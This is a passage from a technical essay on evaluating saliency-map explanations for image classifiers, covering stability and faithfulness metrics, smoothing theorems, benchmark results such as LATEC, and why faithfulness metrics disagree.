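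LRP reduces the jumps in another way. A unit that has just switched on has an output near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the next layer and receives almost no share to pass back. Switching it off then barely changes the map. But versions of LRP that divide each contribution by the sum of them all produce huge shares when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The αβ version avoids this by dividing positive contributions by their own total and negative ones by theirs. It has the lowest score on ViT-B/16, while the version in LATEC is only two places above the gradient.

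### Coarse maps are not always steadier

Some coarse maps change little when noise is added to the image. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Grad-CAM++ has a max-sensitivity of 0.31 on VGG-16, close to the 0.28 of the steadiest method on that network, and attention rollout is among the steadiest methods on ViT-B/16. Coarseness may help because noise that affects single pixels should mostly average out within a grid cell, and Grad-CAM typically starts from only a few dozen cells.

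LATEC reports the opposite result. Every method that scores single pixels ranks above every method that scores regions, so even the plain gradient beats Grad-CAM and attention rollout.

Such a clean split could come from how the metric scales the maps. Suppose a fine map has a value of 1 at 500 of its 50,176 pixels and a coarse map has a value of 1 at 12,500, with zeros everywhere else. Their Euclidean lengths are 22 and 112. If noise moves each map by half its own length, the distances are 11 and 56. The coarse map then looks five times less stable, unless the metric divides each distance by the map's length, in which case the two maps score equally.

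This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Klein and colleagues built on code from Captum and Quantus, and the Quantus documentation doesn't make clear what its version of max-sensitivity divides by. The results on LATEC's other stability metrics are consistent with it. On three metrics that measure relative changes, Grad-CAM and the attention methods all rank in the top six, and Integrated Gradients never ranks above 11th. On a fourth, called continuity, Grad-CAM ranks first and occlusion second.

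Even with the same code and settings, a coarse map doesn't always have low max-sensitivity. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout and LRP attention both assign values to patches 16 pixels wide, but rollout scores 0.21 and LRP attention scores 1.06. LRP attention weights the attention by gradients, which may bring back some of the gradient's instability, while rollout uses only the attention weights. Max-sensitivity therefore seems to depend on what the method computes within each region as well as on the region's size.

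### How many samples a method gets

LIME and Kernel SHAP have the two worst ranks for max-sensitivity in LATEC, but Klein and colleagues used only 10 samples per map for each method. Both methods fit a linear model with one coefficient for each region of the image. Ten samples can determine at most ten coefficients, so if the image has more regions, many different maps fit the samples equally well. Two runs on the same image can then give quite different maps, even without added noise.

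Kernel SHAP does much better with more samples. *Playing the Network Backward* gave it 2,208 samples for 80 regions, and it was clearly steadier than the gradient. Yeh and colleagues found that SHAP has a lower max-sensitivity than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data, partly because the two methods have low robustness. The methods' ranks in the benchmark support this advice at 10 samples. Klein and colleagues tested whether other settings would change the results only for the five top-ranked methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how LIME or Kernel SHAP would rank with a realistic number of samples. Using more samples also takes longer. At 2,208 samples, Kernel SHAP took 6.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.02 for the gradient.

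Expected Gradients also has inconsistent results. Klein and colleagues found that it was the method most consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness overall, and it ranked one place above the gradient on max-sensitivity. Satkiewicz and colleagues, who call it GradientSHAP, found that it had the highest max-sensitivity of any method in their table on all three networks, including 2.47 on PVT.

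Random sampling is a likely cause of the high scores, because the method picks new baselines and new points between baseline and image each time it makes a map. LATEC's version averaged 40 samples, and a version with fewer would vary more. Using the same random draws for every copy would remove this source of variation, but it would also hide that a user who runs the method twice gets two different maps.

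### What goes with a high faithfulness correlation

On LATEC, six of the top seven methods for faithfulness correlation estimate contributions: occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. The other is Grad-CAM. The plain gradient, which gives rates of change, ranks 11th. One would expect this ranking from a test that removes pixels. Occlusion has a particular advantage because its maps consist of measured drops in the model's output when parts of the image are covered.

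The advantage disappears in Satkiewicz and colleagues' scores. The gradient matches Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and has a slightly higher average on VGG11 and PVT. DeepLIFT scores below the gradient on all three networks. One reason may be that their protocol takes absolute values, which puts contribution maps at a disadvantage. Measuring how much of the reversal comes from this choice would require a rerun with signed maps.

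LIME and Kernel SHAP also estimate contributions, but they rank 14th and 13th. The most likely reason is again that they use only 10 samples, which makes their maps change at random between runs, and such maps can't reflect the classifier closely.

The attention methods take the last three places. Raw attention and rollout are not class-specific, and they have no negative values to mark evidence against a class. LRP attention is class-specific but ranks 16th, so neither limitation can fully explain the low ranks.

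Guided Backpropagation is only ninth on faithfulness correlation, but it does well on infidelity, where lower is better, in two studies. It scores 0.15 on Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet images, compared with 0.25 for gradient times input and 0.24 for Integrated Gradients, and it is in the top five on LATEC. Yet its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. It may score well because it highlights edges, and removing a square full of edges tends to lower the class score whatever the network has learned about the object. A map could then predict some of the drops without containing much information about the particular classifier.

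## Whether a steadier map is also a more faithful one

Steadiness and faithfulness conflict at the extremes. The steadiest map is constant and contains no information about the classifier, while an accurate map of a classifier that reacts sharply to small changes must also change sharply. Suppose the class score equals pixel $c$ when $a > b$ and pixel $d$ otherwise, and $a$ is only slightly larger than $b$. Blacking out $c$ removes the whole score, but after a barely visible change that lowers $a$ below $b$, it removes nothing. Any map that predicts these drops must shift its attribution from $c$ to $d$, so a low max-sensitivity here would suggest that the map is wrong.

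Gradient maps often change sharply between similar images when the score drops from blacking out pixels barely change. In the earlier $\max(a, b)$ example, the gradient flips from (1, 0) at the image (1.00, 0.95) to (0, 1) at (0.96, 1.00). Blacking out $a$ lowers the score by 0.05 in the first image and by 0 in the second. The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value predicts drops of 1.00 and 0. Since the prediction changes by 1.00 between the images and the true drop changes by only 0.05, the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.475 for one of them. It is wrong by 0.95 for the first.

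Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a map's predicted drops change by $A$ within the radius, and the actual drops change by at most a smaller amount $B$, then the infidelity is at least $((A - B)/2)^2$ somewhere within the radius. A map whose predicted drops change much more than the actual drops therefore can't be faithful everywhere within the radius, and a steadier map could also be more faithful.

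### What smoothing guarantees

Smoothing replaces the map of an image with a weighted average of the maps of its noisy copies, $\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$, where $k(x,z)$ is the weight of the copy $z$. Theorem 4.1 in Yeh and colleagues' paper limits how sensitive the result can be:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The smoothed map is no more sensitive than the original maps of nearby images are on average, because moving the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, and an average can't change by more than the average change of its parts.

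In the two-pixel example, we can average the gradients over a box that extends 0.2 in each direction from (1.00, 0.95). The gradient is (1, 0) in 62 per cent of the box and (0, 1) in the rest, so the smoothed map is (0.62, 0.38). Moving the input within a radius of 0.1 can change this map to (0.20, 0.80) at most, so smoothing lowers the largest change from 1.41 to about 0.60. The theorem's limit on this change is 1.04, because the gradient can flip within the radius at 73 per cent of the points in the box.

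The theorem doesn't guarantee that a smoothed map has lower max-sensitivity than the original map at the same image. At (1.00, 0.70) the gradient can't flip within the radius, so its max-sensitivity is 0, but the smoothed map can change by 0.35. The theorem also applies to unscaled maps, while Yeh and colleagues' experiments scale every map to length 1. An average of maps that point in different directions is short, so scaling it up enlarges its changes. In the example, scaling raises the 0.60 to 0.76.

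Smoothing also doesn't change which pixel ranks first. Like the gradient, the smoothed map ranks $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ is larger, so the top pixel switches at the same point in both maps. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that distances between maps diverge from human perception, and they measure the stability of the most salient features instead. By that measure, smoothing doesn't make the map in this example any more stable.

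### When smoothing must lower infidelity

Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity, the mean squared error of the drops that a map predicts:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Both constants come from using the maps of nearby images to predict the drops at $x$. $C_1$ is the mean squared difference between the true drops at $x$ and those at its noisy copies, divided by the mean squared error of the predictions. It is small when the classifier's drops are steady and the maps' errors are large. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging the maps. If some nearby maps overestimate a drop and others underestimate it, the errors cancel and $C_2$ is small. If they all make the same error, $C_2$ is 1. Yeh and colleagues take the largest value of each constant over all images.

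Smoothing is sure to beat the nearby average if $C_2$ is less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. With $C_1 = 0.01$, $C_2$ must be below 0.80, and with $C_1 = 0.16$ it must be below 0.20. At $C_1 = 0.25$ the denominator reaches zero, so the theorem requires $C_1$ to be below 1/4, although the paper states the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Keeping a term that the proof discards would change the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, and the bound would then hold for any $C_1$ below 1.

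For the two-pixel image, suppose the perturbation subtracts 1.00 from $a$, 0.95 from $b$, or both, with equal probability. Then $C_1$ is about 0.03 and $C_2$ about 0.50, so the factor in front of the integral is 0.74. The gradients in the box have an average infidelity of 0.24, so the smoothed map's infidelity can be at most 0.18. It is 0.15, half the infidelity of the gradient at the image itself, which is 0.30.

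The guarantee fails when the classifier's drops change sharply between neighbours, as in the example where credit moves from $c$ to $d$. It also fails when all the nearby maps have the same error, since averaging can't remove it, and when the maps are already accurate. If every map perfectly predicted the drops for its own image, each map's only error at $x$ would come from the variation in the drops, so $C_1$ would be 1. Smoothing could then only leave the infidelity at zero or raise it.

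Yeh and colleagues don't report $C_1$ or $C_2$ for any of their networks. The theorem shows that smoothing can improve both metrics, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does so for real classifiers.

### Smoothed maps on three datasets

They smoothed three methods with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. The table shows each score before and after smoothing, and lower scores are better. The first row is for maps of rates of change, and the others are for maps multiplied by the image.

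| Dataset | Gradient, max-sens. | Gradient, infidelity | Integrated Gradients, max-sens. | Integrated Gradients, infidelity | Guided Backprop., max-sens. | Guided Backprop., infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rates of change | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 | 0.85 → 0.23 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
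| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, smoothing improved every score except the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet, which did not change to two decimal places. They therefore slightly overstate the results when they conclude that smoothing improves both metrics for every method on every dataset.

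The two improvements don't always occur together, though. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the gradient's max-sensitivity but lowered its infidelity by only 0.01, which is too small a drop to count as a gain because the figures are averages over 50 images without error bars. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's infidelity fell by 13 per cent, but its max-sensitivity did not change. Only the MNIST maps of rates of change improved greatly on both. For photographs, the results support the claim that smoothing makes maps steadier without increasing infidelity, but they give little support to the claim that it makes them more faithful.

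Yeh and colleagues scaled each map by the factor that made its predictions fit best before computing infidelity, so smoothing didn't lower infidelity simply by shrinking the values.

They also ran the weight-randomisation check on the last layer of a ResNet-50. A lower rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation means more dependence on that layer. Smoothing lowered the gradient's correlation from 0.17 to 0.10, but with absolute values it raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.62. Smoothing therefore made the absolute-value heatmaps, which people usually look at, slightly less dependent on the layer.

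### How much smoothing is too much

Yeh and colleagues also varied the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity kept falling as the noise increased, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

The early improvement makes sense if the slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs that climbs like a staircase, so at any point only one input has an effect. At (20, 11.9) the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that the second input is irrelevant. But raising that input to 15.9 raises the score to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

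Faithfulness later falls because wider smoothing averages in gradients from inputs far from the image. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, now with the image (1.00, 0.20), $a$ determines the score. If the perturbation blacks out $a$, $b$ or both with equal probability, the gradient has an infidelity of 0.013. Smoothing over 0.2 in each direction changes nothing, because $a$ stays larger than $b$ throughout that range. Smoothing over a very wide box gives an averaged gradient of about (0.5, 0.5) and raises the infidelity to 0.087.

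A smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a different classifier, one that averages the original's class score over noisy copies of the input. A user who wants to explain the original classifier therefore gets an explanation of the averaged one. The two classifiers behave alike if the noise is small, but not if it removes details that the original relies on.

In later work, *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) give more weight to the trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. They prove that combining a classifier with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

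This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, which guarantees an improvement only if the original maps are noisy enough and their errors cancel. Once smoothing has removed those errors, further smoothing can only blur the maps. But Tan and Tian's result does show that steadier maps are not always more faithful.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) also treats a smoothed map as an explanation of a substitute model. It notes that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes plain gradient maps noisy, and that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother but less faithful maps. The paper defines an "explanation gap" for the distortion that smoothing causes and measures it for several methods. If a network relies on single pixels, some of the noise in its gradient map is accurate, and a smoother map hides it.

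### Making the classifier steadier instead

Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of a classifier determines the robustness of its explanations, so making the classifier robust is enough to make its explanations robust. One way to do this is adversarial training, which searches for the small changes to each image that most increase the network's error and trains the network to resist them.

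Yeh and colleagues show that, for two classes, the average loss on these altered images is at most the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one for steep gradients and one for curvature. They conclude that adversarial training leads to smooth gradients. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because training can lower the loss on the altered images without lowering its upper bound. If the curvature does fall, so do the upper bounds on the gradient's max-sensitivity and infidelity, and with no curvature at all, the gradient would predict every drop exactly.

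They compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that had undergone adversarial training:

| Method | Max-sens., ordinary | Max-sens., adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

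The values of 2.32 and 2.05 are above 2, the maximum for unit-length maps, so the apparent tenfold improvements are unreliable. The rows for SHAP and Square are safer to use because their ordinary scores match the paper's main results. In those rows, max-sensitivity still drops by about a third for SHAP and about half for Square.

The experiment can't show that the steadier maps are more faithful. Infidelity fell by a factor of about 7 to 9 for all four methods, but this could happen without any map becoming more accurate if removing pixels changed the new network's score 2.6 to 2.9 times less. That is quite plausible for a network trained to resist changes to its input.

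### Why a later benchmark found no gain

Klein and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on five of the methods in LATEC: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. They found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or robustness and left smoothing out of the main comparison.

The smoothing test could hardly have detected a difference in max-sensitivity, because the normalised scores of the first four methods all lie between 0.988 and 1.000, with or without smoothing. Klein and colleagues normalise the scores for each metric and dataset, so a few extreme values could have compressed the rest into a narrow range. The ranks in the main benchmark would be less affected by this, but the smoothing test reports mean scores. Klein and colleagues also sampled only 10 noisy copies per image, with a noise setting of 0.2, whereas Yeh and colleagues used 50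 copies and a radius of 0.1.

The choice of methods also left less room for improvement, because Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients already average gradients over many points. In a separate test on ImageNet, Klein and colleagues did improve robustness by varying the amount of noise that Expected Gradients adds to its samples, which works much like SmoothGrad.

Their conclusion about faithfulness deserves more weight, but it summarises ten metrics that moved in different directions. For gradient times input, the average barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.398, although one metric that correlates saliency with changes in the output rose from 0.35 to 0.64 and ROAD fell from 0.48 to 0.24. DeepLIFT's average fell from 0.422 to 0.345, mostly because its infidelity score dropped from about 0.61 to 0.08. If lower infidelity still means better after normalisation, that drop is a large improvement,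 even though it lowers the average.

Smoothing also had mixed effects on the normalised scores for faithfulness correlation. It raised them from 0.56 to 0.59 for gradient times input and from 0.46 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, lowered them from 0.53 to 0.49 for DeepLIFT SHAP, and hardly changed them for the other two methods.

### No promise about faithfulness correlation

Theorem 4.2 applies only to infidelity, and smoothing can lower infidelity while making faithfulness correlation worse. For example, suppose the classifier is the additive function $3a + 2b + c$ and the image has four pixels equal to 1. If a saliency method returns (6, 4, 2, 0) for the image and half of its noisy copies, and (0, 2, 0, 0) for the other half, the smoothed map is (3, 3, 1, 0).

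With subsets of two pixels and a black baseline, smoothing lowers the infidelity from 10.67 to 0.50, but it also lowers the faithfulness correlation from 1.00 to 0.95, because the original map had the right proportions and the smoothed one gives $a$ and $b$ the same value. The theorem's conditions hold easily here. An additive classifier has the same drops at every nearby image, so $C_1$ is 0, and $C_2$ is 0.06. The infidelity falls only because smoothing corrects the size of the values, which faithfulness correlation ignores. If we first rescale each map by its best factor, as Yeh and colleagues did in their experiments, smoothing raises the infidelity from 0 to 0.18.

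Faithfulness correlation therefore has to be measured directly. In Satkiewicz and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad scored better than the plain gradient on both convolutional networks, but on the transformer PVT it made the maps steadier without raising their faithfulness correlation.

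## Why metrics of faithfulness disagree with one another

Smoothing a map can raise its score on one faithfulness metric and lower it on another. Which saliency method scores best also often depends on the metric. This is partly because some metrics depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, while faithfulness correlation also depends on the sizes of the map's values.

### Removing pixels in order of saliency

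Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels. Deletion, another common metric, removes them in the map's own order:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency value to the lowest, and record the class score of the original image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixel, or a batch of top-ranked pixels, with the baseline and record the new class score.
3. Without restoring anything, replace the next batch and record the score again.
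4. Continue until no original pixels remain. Then plot the class score against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A lower area is better. Insertion instead usually starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first, so a higher area is better.

Pixel flipping is an earlier name for the removal procedure. It began with black-and-white images, where one can literally flip a pixel, and some authors now use the name interchangeably with deletion. Researchers often report its result as an average drop, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

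$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(S(x) - S(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals. A higher value is better. One can also remove the least salient pixels first, and a good map should then keep the class score high for as long as possible.

These metrics also test different sets of pixels than faithfulness correlation does. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels together, while faithfulness correlation samples pixels at random and almost never removes many of the top-ranked ones at once. A random set of 224 pixels from a 224-by-224 photograph contains, on average, only about two of the top 1 per cent. Faithfulness correlation will therefore probably miss a drop in the class score that occurs only after many of the top pixels are removed, which deletion will detect.

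### A reversal on four pixels

The metrics can disagree even on the additive classifier $3a + 2b + c + 0d$. All four pixels of the original image equal 1, so its class score is 6. The table uses a black baseline for every metric, including insertion, and gives areas in points of class score.

| Map | Class score after each removal | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation |
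|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| (100, 2, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| (2, 3, 1, 0) | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The map (100, 2, 1, 0) ranks the pixels correctly, so it has the best possible deletion and insertion areas. But its faithfulness correlation is lower than that of (2, 3, 1, 0), which swaps the top two pixels. Replacing Pearson correlation with a rank correlation over the same six pairs of pixels removes the conflict, because the first map then scores 0.99 and the second 0.74.

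Someone who only wants to find the most important pixel should prefer (100, 2, 1, 0). But that map implies that $a$ matters fifty times as much as $b$, when the true ratio is 3 to 2. The other map gives a ratio of 2 to 3, which is also wrong but much closer.

Deletion and insertion can rank maps in opposite orders when pixels interact, but not on an additive classifier if they use the same baseline, because there removing a pixel lowers the score by as much as restoring it raises the score. In the earlier classifier $4\max(a, b) + 2c$, the order $a, b, c, d$ has a deletion area of 2.75 and an insertion area of 4.25. The order $a, c, b, d$ has 3.25 and 4.75, so it is worse on deletion and better on insertion. Removing $a$ and $b$ one after the other improves deletion, since the $\max$ term falls only when both are gone. For insertion, restoring $b$ straight after $a$ leaves the score unchanged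 and delays the gain from $c$. None of the 24 possible orders is best on both metrics.

### Rankings that change from image to image

Psychologists often have to judge the reliability of tests that measure things they can't observe directly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied the statistics psychologists use for this to metrics for saliency maps. They treated each image as a rater and checked whether the raters ranked the saliency methods in the same order.

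The experiment used a convolutional network that reached 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. The four saliency methods were the absolute gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). An edge detector served as a comparison. The two metrics were pixel flipping and a version of faithfulness correlation that removes a single pixel at a time, each applied to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in an image.

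The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the four saliency methods, excluding the edge detector. A value of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Each of the two columns is for a different replacement colour.

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel faithfulness correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
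| Pixel flipping, most salient first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Pixel flipping, least salient first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Every version of every metric fell well below that, and the highest value, with the edge detector included, was 0.48. Averages over 10,000 images can still separate the methods, but the method with the best average may well score worse than another on any single image.

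Noise could explain much of the result for faithfulness correlation. With 100 pixels per image, even an unrelated map typically scores about 0.1 above or below zero, and all the methods averaged close to zero. The ranking on a single image would then be mostly chance. Pixel flipping became more consistent as more pixels were removed. When they were replaced with the average colour, alpha rose from 0.19 at 20 pixels to 0.37 at 100, so some of pixel flipping's unreliability also came from the settings.

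Whether the most or least salient pixels were removed first affected the results more than noise can explain. When the most salient went first, gradient times input did best if the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least salient went first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also produce negative values, so their "least salient" pixels are the ones that supposedly count against the class. Removing them should raise the class score, but the network already gave 59 per cent of the images a probability of at least 0.99, which left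 almost no room for an increase. On the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8, both methods did better than a random order.

The study also correlated the metrics with each other across images, separately for each saliency method. The rank correlation between one-pixel faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping (most salient pixels first) ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the absolute gradient. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't measure the same underlying quantity.

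In their results, the correlation between the two directions of pixel flipping reached 0.77 for DeepSHAP. This means that images with good scores in one direction tended to have bad scores in the other, because a large average drop is good if the most salient pixels are flipped first and bad if the least salient are flipped first. The correlation likely arises because the network loses confidence more easily on some images than others, whichever pixels are flipped. Correlations across images can reflect this difference even if they contain little information about the maps.

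The study covers one small network on one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a general assessment of the metrics.

### Which metrics agree

One can avoid the problem of fragile images by averaging each metric over many images before comparing how the metrics rank the methods. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did this for 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023). They scored nine saliency methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-50.

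Agreement between two metrics was measured with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that the metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two metrics counted as potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so this threshold allows at most three conflicting pairs.

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity met this standard on ImageNet, with a tau of 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.00 for VGG-16, and narrowly missed it on CIFAR-10 with 0.88. No pair of faithfulness metrics was redundant, or even significantly correlated on every combination of network and dataset.

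The metric closest to faithfulness correlation was faithfulness estimate, which also correlates saliency with drops in class probability but removes pixels in a fixed sequence instead of at random. Despite this shared idea, the two metrics disagreed on six of 66 pairs for ResNet-50 (tau = 0.82) and nine of 66 for VGG-16 (tau = 0.73) on ImageNet, or roughly one comparison in ten.

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on the rank of each saliency method. For each combination of dataset and network, they checked whether the ranks that all the metrics gave a method were less spread out than random ranks, at a significance level of 10 per cent. They did the same for the stability and complexity metrics.

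Across the three groups of metrics, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. The faithfulness metrics never did so for occlusion. For Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. The test has little power with a dozen or fewer ranks, so a failed test does not prove that the metrics disagree. But random ranks would pass about 10 per cent of the time, so 27 per cent is not much agreement.

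The table gives some of the overall image ranks behind these results, where 1 is the best of 17. Region perturbation is pixel flipping applied to whole patches.

| Metric | Occlusion | LRP attention | DeepLIFT SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 16 | 5 | 13 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
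| Insertion | 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| ROAD | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 6 | 12 | 17 |

Across all eleven faithfulness metrics, occlusion's ranks have a standard deviation of 5.1, slightly more than the 4.9 expected from random ranks. Kernel SHAP's ranks vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.7, but its maps, made from only 10 samples, score consistently poorly.

Klein and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to similarities between particular metrics and saliency methods. For example, region perturbation and occlusion both cover patches, so occlusion scores well on region perturbation. It scores worse on metrics that remove a few pixels at a time, because it gives similar values to all the pixels in a region and has little basis for ranking them individually.

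Metrics with similar procedures tend to rank saliency methods similarly. Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion form one group, and faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate form another. ROAD, which fills in removed pixels more naturally to avoid strange-looking images, correlates negatively with the metrics it was meant to improve on.

An average over many metrics can therefore mislead. If three of five metrics remove a few pixels at a time in order of saliency, the average counts the advantage of a method that suits that procedure three times. Klein and colleagues recommend a diverse set of metrics and report the spread of the ranks alongside the average. This helps readers see a conflict, but not decide which metric to trust.

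### Maps that explain nothing

A more direct way to test a metric is to give it a map that contains no information about the classifier. Stassin and colleagues used random values, the output of an edge filter, and a bright spot in the centre of every image. A good faithfulness metric should rank all three at the bottom.

None of the faithfulness metrics did this consistently. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping and its patch-based version, selectivity, gave the random map a good rank. The central spot sometimes ranked best and sometimes worst on a metric that tests whether the class probability rises as pixels are added in order of importance. The faithfulness metrics were also the only group whose rankings did not agree at all across networks and datasets.

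The random map probably did well because it scatters the removed pixels, which disturbs every part of the image, and the classifier may then lose confidence because the image looks strange. A map that highlights one object removes a compact area first and leaves the rest of the photograph intact. Gradient maps would benefit in the same way as the random map, because their highest values are also scattered. Stassin and colleagues found that gradient maps usually scored better than the others, and they suggest comparing gradient methods only with each other, and Grad-CAM and its relatives only with each other.

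The dummy maps also exposed a problem with metrics outside the faithfulness group. Some of these metrics reward a map for changing when the network's weights change, and the random map did well on them because it changes every time.

### Bad measurement or an open question

One explanation for this disagreement is that some metrics are unreliable. They may use too few samples, or feed the classifier images so strange that its output means little. If so, researchers should find the faulty metrics and repair or discard them. Projects such as MetaQuantus, which looks for reliable metrics, take this approach. The random map's good ranks suggest that some metrics do need repair.

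Measurement error can't fully explain the disagreement, though. In the four-pixel example, deletion and faithfulness correlation still rank different maps first, even though the calculation uses every pair of pixels rather than a sample, and the classifier is a simple formula that remains reliable on unfamiliar images.

Shanklin and colleagues make the same point with an example in which features interact. Their classifier has four features and a class score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, but removing the last two together lowers it by 19. The map (12, 3, 2, 1) has a perfect infidelity of 0 when the perturbations remove single features. Yet its top two features are the worst pair selected by any of the three maps they compare, whether one removes only that pair or keeps only that pair. Removing it lowers the score by 14, while removing another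 map's top pair lowers it by 19.

The metrics may therefore measure different things under the same name, as Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion suggests. A stronger claim would be that researchers disagree about what faithfulness is. One might hold that a faithful map must match the calculation inside the network, and another that it must predict what happens when pixels are removed. No experiment could settle that dispute, because the two sides would accept different evidence.

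Shanklin and colleagues reject this reading for the metrics they study. They argue instead that the metrics share one idea of faithfulness, that a map should accurately represent the classifier's behaviour, but that this idea is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the map means.

To support this, they rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: the altered images to compare with the original, the quantity to record for each comparison, and the way to combine the results. The table shows four of the eight.

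| Metric | Altered images | Recorded quantity | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of $n$ pixels replaced | score drop, paired with summed saliency | Pearson correlation |
| Infidelity | random perturbations | squared gap between predicted and actual drop | mean |
| Pixel flipping (AOPC) | top-ranked pixels replaced | score drop | mean |
| Insertion | only top-ranked pixels restored | class score | mean |

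Faithfulness correlation uses the map only to compute the sums that it compares with the drops in the classifier's output. The map doesn't affect which images the classifier is given. Pixel flipping and insertion use the map only to choose which pixels to replace or restore. So multiplying one of the map's values by fifty can greatly lower the faithfulness correlation without changing the deletion curve.

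Each rewritten metric ranks maps exactly as the original does. Shanklin and colleagues argue from this that the metrics define different quantities, so computing them more precisely would not make them agree. All eight also use the same kind of evidence, the classifier's scores on the original image and on altered ones, which counts against the idea that they measure rival concepts.

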